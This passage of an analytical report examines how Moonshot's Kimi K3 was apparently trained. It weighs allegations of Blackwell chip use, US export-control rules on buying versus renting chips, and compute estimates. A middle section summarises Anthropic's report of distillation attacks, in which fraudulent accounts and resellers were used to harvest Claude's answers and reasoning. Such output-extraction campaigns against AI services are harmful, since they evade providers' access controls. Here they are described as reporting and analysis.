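Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", though Liu's quoted remarks are about intellectual property rather than chips. The quoted sentence doesn't name a Thai company, and none seems to have replied. In May the Bangkok company SiamAI had responded to an earlier US accusation by denying that it exported servers to China (Reuters, *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China*, 2026). That denial has no bearing on whether anyone in Thailand rented GB300s to Moonshot.

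About a week after Kratsios's post, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. It cited three people who knew about the matter and said this confirmed part of Kratsios's statement. Ferreira writes that Moonshot reportedly used two Chinese firms that had Blackwells in their own data centres. Neither had enough, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect servers of eight chips each, including servers in different data centres.

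This differs from what Kratsios described. GB300s normally come in racks of 72, while a server with eight Blackwells would usually hold B200s or B300s. The two firms' data centres also seem to be in China, because Ferreira notes that the chips were there despite Chinese import restrictions as well as American export rules. Moonshot could have got chips from several sources, so all the accounts may be right. But the three people cited by The Information support only the general claim that Moonshot used Blackwells, not the claim about GB300s in Thailand.

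The account from Bloomberg's source on procurement matches Kratsios's better on geography, since Thailand is in Southeast Asia. But that person described a way to get Blackwells and did not say whether any of them were used for K3.

These accounts may not be independent. Kratsios presumably relied on government information, but the government could have heard from some of the same people as the journalists. Bloomberg's source could be one of The Information's three. Both news reports also appeared after Kratsios's post, so their sources could have known what the government was alleging. But at least one of The Information's sources probably had separate knowledge, because anyone merely repeating the allegation would probably have mentioned Thailand, and the story of two firms with too few chips is quite specific.

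Most other coverage adds no new sources. Asia Tech Review presents Kratsios's claim as a competing description of the Alibaba cluster, but Kratsios posted it more than a week before Bloomberg reported on the cluster.

### Buying and renting

Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, wherever it operates. Some exporters began to doubt this in May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing a newer rule that had absorbed part of the requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Selling GB300s to a Moonshot subsidiary in Thailand therefore required a licence, just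 as selling them to Moonshot in Beijing did.

Renting was different, because BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from serving remote customers in China until BIS changed the rules in November 2026. The new rule has made the legal status of earlier rentals less clear, because it includes statements about them that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

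Kratsios's word "acquired" suggests a purchase, which would have been illegal without a licence, but his word "accessed" could describe a lawful rental. Bloomberg's source did not specify which it was. According to The Information, Moonshot used chips that belonged to other firms. But if those chips were in China, shipping them there required a licence no matter who used them afterwards. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that BIS was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in the same week as Kratsios's post.

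### How many Blackwells would have mattered

The table compares a GB300 with three Hopper chips, using commonly published specifications. Speeds are dense peaks in trillion FLOP per second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Chips joined by the fastest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 8 |
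| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 8 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 8 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 72 |

The GB300 row is for one of the 72 chips in a rack. Nvidia also uses the name for a module that holds two of these chips, so a report that counts "GB300s" could be off by a factor of two.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the number of GB300s that equals 20,000 of the faster Hopper chips is

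20,000 × 989 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 7,900

or about 110 racks. This assumes the same utilisation for both generations. Faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data, and if GB300s reached only 25% while Hopper chips reached 35%, it would take about 11,000 of them.

A cluster of 2,000 GB300s would deliver 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. If Moonshot already had 20,000 H200s, this would increase its total computing power by a quarter. The main run on 30 trillion tokens would then take 25 days instead of 31, if the two kinds of chip could share the work perfectly. Moonshot is unlikely to have linked Blackwell servers across data centres just to save six days, though the extra chips could have freed some of the H200s for experiments.

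The same 2,000 GB300s would matter far more if Alibaba's chips are H20s, because about 1,200 GB300s would match 20,000 H20s. The main run would take 210 days on the H20s but 124 days on the 2,000 GB300s alone, which would leave Moonshot much more time to design K3 before the run and to do the later training.

Blackwell also makes 8-bit training easier. Low-precision numbers are usually grouped in small blocks, each with a shared scale that the chip has to apply. Blackwell's matrix units can apply these scales directly, whereas DeepSeek needed a separate step to do so on its H800s. At the 8-bit peak speed, the 124 days could fall to 62 at best. But there is no evidence that Moonshot did K3's main run in 8-bit arithmetic.

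### What K3's number formats reveal

K3's published version uses two of these block formats, MXFP4 (four bits per number) for most of its weights and MXFP8 (eight bits) for the intermediate results that pass through the model.

An MXFP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. With a scale of 1/64, for example, a stored 3 stands for 3/64. The scales and the parts of K3 that Moonshot kept at 16 bits take up extra space, so the download averages more than four bits per parameter.

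Blackwell chips can multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, but software for Hopper chips has to convert the weights to a larger format before each multiplication. MXFP4 models can still run on Hopper this way, and SemiAnalysis tested K3 on H200s. Storing the weights in MXFP4 saves memory and the time spent reading it even with the conversion, but the model may run more slowly and cost more to run than on Blackwell.

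Moonshot introduced these formats only at the fine-tuning stage, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3*, so we can't infer from them whether the main training run used Blackwells.

Even the later stages did not require Blackwells. Moonshot used quantisation-aware training, which adapts a model to coarse weights before its release. Whenever the model makes a prediction, the software rounds each weight to the nearest value that MXFP4 allows, but it applies the training adjustments to an unrounded copy. A chip can hold the rounded values as ordinary 16-bit numbers, so this also works on Hopper. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, also have most of their weights in MXFP4, and OpenAI trained them on Hopper H100s.

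Moonshot says it chose the formats for "broad hardware compatibility". That is plausible, because MXFP4 is an open standard that some non-Nvidia chips also support. A developer that cared only about Blackwell might well have preferred NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format for those chips.

On its page for K3, NVIDIA (2026) lists Blackwell as the supported hardware and GB300s as the test hardware. This describes how Nvidia runs the finished model. Nvidia did not develop K3 and added it to its service only in August.

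### The chips that Moonshot mentions

Moonshot's announcement mentions several kinds of chip, but no Blackwells. The test in which models sped up low-level programs used Hopper chips and chips from an unnamed "alternative vendor". Another test, in which K3 wrote its own compiler, used the L20, a smaller Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

Moonshot ran some of the evaluations on H20s. PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI models train other models, officially uses an H100, but Moonshot ran it on an H20. For SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, it used a version with speed requirements recalibrated for the H20. So the company had H20s to spare and apparently found it easier to adapt a benchmark than to set aside a faster chip.

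Ferreira reports that Moonshot also relies on H20s to serve its users. This makes it somewhat more likely that the 20,000 Hopper chips are H20s, but it is weak evidence against what several people told Bloomberg, that the chips were H200s. Moonshot could have both, and evaluations need only a few chips.

In its announcement, Moonshot recommends running K3 on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", meaning systems in which fast links connect at least that many chips. Ferreira describes this as a recommendation of at least 64 H20s, but the announcement doesn't specify the H20. A GB300 rack and some Chinese systems meet Moonshot's description, but an ordinary Hopper server has only eight chips. Moonshot clearly designed K3 for such large systems, though its advice to customers doesn't show where it trained the model.

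Moonshot's failure to mention Blackwell chips is also weak evidence that it didn't use them. If it had, it would have had good reason to keep quiet about them, and its published attention software runs on both Hopper and Blackwell chips.

### Reports since August

The evidence that has appeared since August is about Moonshot's later search for chips. The disputed documents on 32 servers in Qingyang describe a deal worth 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. According to Stan, Bloomberg estimated that the price per server was about 350% above the going rate in the US. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro both said they do no business with the firms involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The change could have been made to correct an error or to hide the connection.

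Even if the documents are genuine, the servers would hold only 256 B300s, equal to about 580 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. They would need almost three years to repeat K3's main run with 30 trillion tokens. A company willing to pay such a price for so few chips probably had no large supply of Blackwells in August.

In November, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. Hess (2026) notes in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law did not yet restrict this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for serving users but also asked about training clusters. Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia after the rules changed that month, two people told The Information (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to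 Access Nvidia Chips*). These reports make it more plausible that Moonshot had rented Blackwells abroad before, but none of them describes how it trained K3.

### Where Blackwells would have helped most

The detail about joining servers across data centres fits reinforcement learning better than the main run. Suppose Moonshot had 1,000 GB300s at each of two sites, with a connection of 100 gigabits per second between them. If each site trained its own copy of K3, the sites would have to exchange about 5.6 terabytes of adjustments after every batch, which would take more than seven minutes. With batches of 67 million tokens, the size Moonshot used for K2, the arithmetic for each batch would take only about 24 seconds. The chips could easily be idle most of the time, though a much faster connection or less frequent exchanges would help.

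In reinforcement learning, one site can write the attempts while the other trains on them. The training site has to send the new weights to the other site after each update, which would take about two minutes at four bits. Feng and Bertoncini's updates to K3 took up to half an hour each, so a two-minute delay would be tolerable. The 4-bit weights would also let Blackwells use their fastest arithmetic when writing the attempts. But The Information's sources reportedly didn't specify which stage of K3's training Moonshot needed the joined servers for.

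Moonshot probably used some Blackwells for K3, given The Information's three sources. If it also had 20,000 H200s, it did not need Blackwells for the main run, and they would have been most useful for reinforcement learning and for serving K3. If the Hopper chips were H20s, Moonshot would have done better to use the Blackwells for the main run and the H20s to generate text, because an H20 reads its memory half as fast as a GB300 but does only about a seventeenth as much arithmetic. In that case, K3 would have been very hard to train on schedule without Blackwells, unless Moonshot used far fewer than 30 trillion tokens.

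## The view that answers taken from American models made the difference

Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model on the same day that he accused it of using Blackwell chips. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, he wrote on X, according to *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026). If he is right, Moonshot got some of K3's ability from a model that Anthropic had paid to train, so Moonshot's own chips don't have to account for all of it.

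### The accusations and the replies

Kratsios did not describe the information. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

Since April, the US government had been accusing entities based in China of distilling American models. An analysis from Fudan University quotes a memorandum of 23 April in which Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" distillation. That month, the State Department ordered a worldwide effort to publicise such copying, in a cable that named Moonshot.

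The most detailed accusation is older and comes from Anthropic. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

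Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts to collect answers on coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision, and later tried to extract Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer. Anthropic says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its claims are specific, unlike Kratsios's, but it competes with Moonshot and published only totals and descriptions, not the logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

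The Next Web reported that Anthropic has also accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of a campaign with 25,000 fake accounts, the largest so far. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, but the accusation doesn't include sharing the answers with Moonshot.

In the best-known reply from inside Moonshot, employee Randy Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, adding, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*).

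Several AI experts said on X that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because a model's outputs aren't copyrighted. That may be legally correct, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled American models or how much computing that saved.

### What a stronger model's answers can save

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer fine-tunes its model on a stronger model's answers to many problems. This can replace a lot of trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for all of them. If it almost never solves a problem, nearly all of that writing is wasted, and if it never does, there is no success to reward. A good worked answer shows the model what to write at every step.

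Suppose Moonshot wanted one correct solution to each of a million hard problems, and each attempt took 10,000 tokens. If its own model succeeded once in 50 attempts, it would have to generate 500 billion tokens. At 5% utilisation, that would take about 600,000 GPU-hours on the faster Hopper chips. If the model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, generating the solutions would take about 12 million GPU-hours, compared with a middle estimate of 15 million for K3's main run. If Moonshot took the answers from a stronger model instead, it would only have to train on 10 billion tokens, which would take the full cluster about 15 minutes.

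A million is a realistic number. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets have been on the order of a million prompts. He thinks answers from American models help most when a model moves into a new field where American developers are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The answers need to include the reasoning, because final answers alone are very hard to train on. This fits Anthropic's claim that Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning.

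But Lambert describes fine-tuning as only the first step. A developer still has to generate and filter more examples and then do extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to. So distillation probably matters less than it did a few years ago.

Anthropic says a stronger model can also write the tasks for reinforcement learning and grade the attempts. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude for grading. Anthropic mentions tens of thousands of tasks, while Moonshot made K3's sandboxes from about 1.5 million starting images, so borrowed tasks on that scale would probably have been a small part of the total. Lambert doubts that grading helps much, because it is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use that way.

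The largest saving might be in research. A company that can study a strong model's answers may be able to skip some experiments, and experiments seem to take more computing than final training runs. Nobody has published an estimate of this saving.

### The number of tokens Moonshot could have collected

The alleged collections are far too small to replace pre-training. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the exchanges, so the table assumes either 2,000 or 10,000 useful tokens in each.

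| Collection | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Share of 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical fine-tuning set | 1 million | 2 billion | 10 billion | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Moonshot's alleged exchanges | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 0.02% to 0.11% |
| All three companies' alleged exchanges | 16 million | 32 billion | 160 billion | 0.1% to 0.5% |

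To collect 30 trillion tokens, Moonshot would have needed 3 billion exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, nearly 900 times the number Anthropic alleges. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 30 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 billion. Renting the chips to train on that much text would cost $23 million to $45 million at the prices Denain and Wu use.

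At the same price, 34 billion tokens would cost $1.7 million, which Moonshot could easily afford. These tokens could also affect the model far out of proportion to their number, since a developer would use them near the end of training and perhaps repeat them several times. But Moonshot would still have had to train a base model on trillions of other tokens, so the estimate of 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run hardly changes even if all the accusations are true.

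### Whether the dates allow it

Xian's count of 15 days omits Fable's first release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model came out on 9 June. On 12 June the US government restricted foreigners' access to it, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't quickly check users' nationality. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable was available for about three days in June and 15 in July before K3's announcement.

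Anthropic had disclosed a closely related model, Mythos, on 7 April but declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Resellers with fake accounts presumably couldn't offer access to it.

Moonshot almost certainly didn't do K3's main run after Fable appeared. In the middle case, the run takes 31 days on the whole cluster. If it had started on 9 June, the day Fable came out, it would have ended on 10 July and left six days for all the later training. In the low case, the run takes 16 days and would have left three weeks, but only if Moonshot had begun it that same day.

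Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on answers collected in June. In three days, 500 accounts could collect a million answers if each sent a request about every two minutes. Chinese developers can also react fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Moonshot would then have had 34 days for reinforcement learning and for merging the nine specialist models. That might have been enough, since the hypothetical reinforcement learning considered earlier would take 25 days on the full cluster at 5% utilisation. But Moonshot would have needed a finished base model in the second week of June, or it would have had to repeat later training that was already under way. It seems more likely that any answers from June went into one or two of the specialists, or into a late round of corrections.

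Answers from July could have affected only the last adjustments. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no effect as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models.

The dates don't rule out older Claude models, which were available for much longer. Moonshot could have reused the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February and collected more in the spring. So the broad claim that K3 learned something from Claude is much more plausible than Kratsios's claim about Fable.

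### Signs in the model itself

K3 briefly identified itself as Claude when someone asked it about the weather in New York, according to The AI Daily Brief. Lambert attributes such slips by Chinese models to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. That would be evidence of distillation, but it wouldn't show which Claude model Moonshot used or how much of its text. K3 could also have picked up the name from Claude conversations that people posted online.

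K3's weaknesses are harder to interpret. A British institute found that K3 was far behind the leading models at cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports a similar gap in mathematics. The article suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay from the week after K3's announcement, discusses a possible reason for the cybersecurity gap. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained on its answers would learn general coding but little about attacks.

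This argument is clever but not very convincing. Fable has no similar reason to refuse mathematics, so refusals don't explain K3's weakness there. Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on both mathematics and cybersecurity. K3 also did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a private cybersecurity test, according to the essay, so its weakness in that subject may depend on the test.

According to the essay, distillation from Claude is "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. It puts K3 about six months behind the leading closed models overall, with the later training closer to them and the pre-training further behind. Using Claude's answers in the later training would produce that pattern, but so would heavy spending on Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. The essay also gives Fable as the probable main source, which is hard to reconcile with the dates.

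K3's overall capability doesn't require a special explanation either. In a preliminary result, it fell exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If distillation was decisive for K3, it must have helped the earlier models by a similar amount, or some other source of progress must have weakened.

Moonshot's published training methods are also evidence against a large role for Fable. To merge the nine specialists, Moonshot relied on the probabilities that they assigned to the final model's tokens. Anthropic normally gives customers only text, not probabilities, so Fable could not have taken a specialist's place in this step.

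Moonshot would hardly have listed Claude's answers among its training data, so their absence from the report proves little. But the report does show a large amount of work that copied answers can't replace. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Researchers who train fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and have often got better results from a smaller one.

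### What could settle it

The most useful records are Anthropic's logs from 9 to 12 June and from 1 to 16 July, which should show whether accounts linked to Moonshot collected large numbers of Fable's answers. Kratsios's information may well have come from these logs, since Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities.

The logs would need careful reading, because running benchmarks on a rival's model also produces many similar coding prompts, though probably thousands rather than millions. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes the announcement in which Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience compared with Claude Fable 5". Moonshot presumably had some access to Fable to make that comparison.

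Logs can show that Moonshot collected answers but not that it trained K3 on them. Anthropic could test for that training using K3's public weights. It could compare the probabilities K3 assigns to answers that Fable gave the suspected accounts with those it assigns to similar answers that Fable gave other customers. If the probabilities were consistently higher for the first group, K3 was probably trained on those answers. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the difference, so a negative result would be less informative than a positive one.

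Watermarks won't help trace Fable's answers in K3's training. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic announced the watermark on 14 August for future models and said older ones would get it later, so Fable's answers from June and July presumably don't have it. The watermark also works poorly on code, where there is often only one correct choice, and coding was one of the main things Moonshot allegedly wanted.

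Moonshot could settle the narrower claim about Fable with its own records. If a dated copy of K3 from before 9 June performed almost as well as the released model, that would show that Fable contributed little. To answer the broader claim about Claude, Moonshot would have to let an independent reviewer examine its fine-tuning data.

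## What Kimi K3 shows about US export controls

Whether anyone broke US law in supplying Moonshot's 20,000 Hopper chips depends on which models they are, when Nvidia sold them and where they went. The US government has changed its export rules almost every year since 2022, and Nvidia has twice designed a Hopper chip to fall just within them.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It later said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that passed two thresholds, one for calculation and one for communication with other chips.

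BIS now calls its measure of computing performance total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The threshold was 4,800, and the H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The threshold for communication was 600 GB per second, and the H100's links carry 900. The H800's slower links kept it below the communication threshold, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

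That lasted only a few months. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the communication test from the controls, so the H800 needed a licence too. The change was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it at once. The bureau also set a lower threshold, at a TPP of 2,400, for chips with enough performance for their area. Nvidia's next chip, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

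The 2023 revision also introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies' units outside China. Until 17 November 2023, Alibaba's Singapore unit could have bought H100s for a data centre in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that requirement on 31 May, but allowed legitimate operators of existing data centres to keep using the chips they had.

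Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence from early 2024 until 9 April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company it needed one. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

The H200 came out after the 2023 revision and has the same TPP as the H100, so for two years Nvidia had practically no chance of a licence to sell it to China. President Trump announced a change in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is within both limits, while the GB300 exceeds them.

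An applicant has to show that its shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half its shipments to American customers. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips before export. The presumption of refusal still applies to sales to Chinese companies' units in other countries, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting licensed H200s in Hangzhou than in Singapore.

| Chip | Sale into China | Sale to a Chinese company's unit elsewhere |
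|---|---|---|
| H100 | Licence always needed; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 | No licence needed in most countries until 17 November 2023 |
| H800 | No licence needed until 23 October 2023 | No licence needed in most countries until autumn 2023 |
| H200 | Licence always needed; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 | Licence always needed; presumption of refusal |
| H20 | No licence needed until 9 April 2025; licences possible since August 2025 | Much the same |

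An American export licence isn't enough to get Nvidia chips into China, because Beijing has its own restrictions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over a suspected security hole in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away, before Beijing approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November supply was running short on both remaining lawful routes, which were renting abroad and buying Nvidia cards weak enough to comply with US rules.

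### Where Alibaba's chips could have come from

Alibaba could have assembled 20,000 Hopper chips without anyone breaking the law. The table compares the main possibilities with what Bloomberg's sources said about H200s and with Alibaba's denial that it supplied any.

| Origin of the chips | Legal at the time? | Fits the H200 reports? | Fits Alibaba's denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s bought before late October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
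| H20s bought in 2024 or early 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| H100s bought by an Alibaba unit abroad before 17 November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| H200s imported under licence in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| H200s rented abroad from a non-Chinese owner | Generally, until November 2026 | Yes | Only if "from us" excludes re-leased chips |
| H200s smuggled into China | No | Yes | Only if someone else supplied them |

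So the lawful origins that easily fit the denial all involve a chip other than the H200. H20s would have been the easiest to find. IFP estimates that there were a million in China in 2025, so 20,000 would have been 2% of the stock. H800s would have been nearly three years old when Moonshot trained K3. That is old for a training cluster but still usable, and Moonshot had already trained K2 on H800s.

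Licensed H200s would have had to arrive quickly to be used in K3's main training run. If K3's later training took two months, a 31-day main run had to begin by mid-April 2026, three months after the January rule. Before then, Nvidia or a dealer would have had to win approval from both governments, have the chips tested in America and ship them, and Alibaba would have had to install them. This could have been done for some chips, but 20,000 would have been a lot to deliver and install in that time.

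BIS should be able to check from its own records whether Alibaba rented licensed H200s to Moonshot, because its January rule requires an applicant to list the chips' remote users in China.

For chips abroad, the export rules depended on who owned them. A Malaysian company could lawfully buy H200s in 2025 and rent them to Alibaba, which could pass the capacity on to Moonshot. If Alibaba's own subsidiary bought the same chips for the same building, the seller needed a licence that BIS would refuse by default. An engineer in Beijing could use the cluster remotely in the same way in either case.

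### Whether the controls failed

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. In May 2025 he predicted that Chinese researchers would use their own, second-best chips, and said that "export controls gave them the spirit" to develop alternatives (Financial Times, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). K3 appeared more than a year later and seems to strengthen his argument, because almost four years after the first controls, a company that could not freely buy the best chips released a model only a few points behind the American leaders.

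But K3 is poor evidence for the process Huang described, because every published account of its training involves Nvidia chips. LongCat 2.0 would be a better example, because Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, reportedly trained it wholly on Chinese chips. If so, a Chinese developer can complete a large training run without Nvidia chips, and the controls can't be expected to stop Chinese AI altogether.

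That would not show that Chinese chips are as good or as plentiful as Nvidia's. Meituan may have needed more chips, time or engineers than a company using H200s would. One finished run is also little evidence of how many such runs China's chipmakers could support at once. Moonshot apparently doesn't regard Chinese chips as an equal substitute, since it spent the autumn looking for Nvidia chips in Europe and Southeast Asia.

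The lag between Chinese and American models is weak evidence on whether the controls work. K3 is about six months behind the best closed models by one estimate mentioned earlier, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index falls on the trend of earlier Chinese models. K3 might have fallen below that trend if the controls had been slowing Chinese developers more each year, or risen above it if the controls had stopped working. But most of the trend dates from after the controls began in October 2022, so it can't show how close Chinese models would have come without them.

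Moonshot trails leading US developers by much more in computing power than in model ability. In 2024 xAI announced a cluster five times the size of the one Moonshot reportedly uses two years later. Moonshot made up for much of that difference, perhaps by using better methods, training on answers from other companies' models, or following developers who had already found what works. So the export controls may have limited Moonshot's computing power but done little to hold back its models.

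Whether that counts as failure also depends on the aim of the controls. In 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described that aim in terms of military advantage, and a commercial chatbot is weak evidence of whether the controls achieved it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, November 2026) has the harder aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips. The earlier rules fell short of that aim, since Moonshot trained K3 while they were in force.

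### Whether offshore access is the gap

Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, thinks the controls are sound but incomplete. He told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, which gives China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The argument is logically strong, because a chip can do the same arithmetic for a training run whether it is in Johor or Shanghai.

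Moonshot's behaviour fits this view. Bloomberg's source described a way to get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, and Moonshot reportedly dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia once the rules changed. Moonshot would have had little reason to make such a deal if it could easily get the same chips in China.

Yet offshore rental may have contributed little to K3 itself. According to The Information, the Blackwells that helped to train K3 were in two Chinese firms' data centres, apparently in China. Shipping them there without a licence was illegal long before November 2026, and a rule against renting chips abroad would not have prevented it.

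The physical diversion of restricted chips to China seems to be large. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. A Hopper chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million Hopper chips, or fewer Blackwells, which draw more power. The 20,000-chip cluster that Bloomberg described would draw about 28 megawatts, less than 2% of the 1.5 gigawatts.

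Documents filed in China also connect a GB300 rack, used as security for a $14 million loan, to a site in Shanghai, according to a report linked in EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The site has links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

If Alibaba's cluster consists of H800s, the most important gap in the export controls was in the 2022 rule. BIS left chips with slower interconnects uncontrolled, apparently because it thought large training runs depended on fast interconnects. They do to some extent, and DeepSeek had to work hard to keep its H800s from sitting idle. But by the estimate used throughout this report, DeepSeek got about as much useful arithmetic from each H800 as Meta got from each H100. Nvidia could sell H800s to China for only a few months, but buyers could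 keep using them afterwards.

The H20 was a more effective compromise. A million H20s can do only as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 150,000 H100s, and K3 would have been very hard to train on time with 20,000 of them. BIS could still have worried about the H20 because it is good at serving models and generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning, both of which have become a larger part of developers' work since 2023.

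### Whether the controls hold Moonshot back

Shortly before K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Moonshot soon paused its subscriptions, which is some evidence for this claim. But a shortage after a successful launch is weak evidence about export controls, because companies in any country can underestimate demand, and no company keeps thousands of chips idle in case its next model is popular.

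The prices are stronger evidence. If the disputed documents about 32 servers in Qingyang are genuine, Moonshot agreed to pay about four and a half times the American rate. Trade restrictions would explain such a difference between two countries, whereas a shortage of money or a mistaken forecast wouldn't, though Beijing's limits on imports must account for part of it. Downing's report that the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million in November gives some independent support.

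The firm that called Chinese labs short of computing power also estimates that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips got past the controls. Both can be true because many companies share those chips, and larger ones such as ByteDance and Alibaba presumably have most of them. A start-up of 300 people can therefore still be renting capacity from its investor, even in a country with a million good chips. American companies, meanwhile, were already building single sites of about a gigawatt in 2025.

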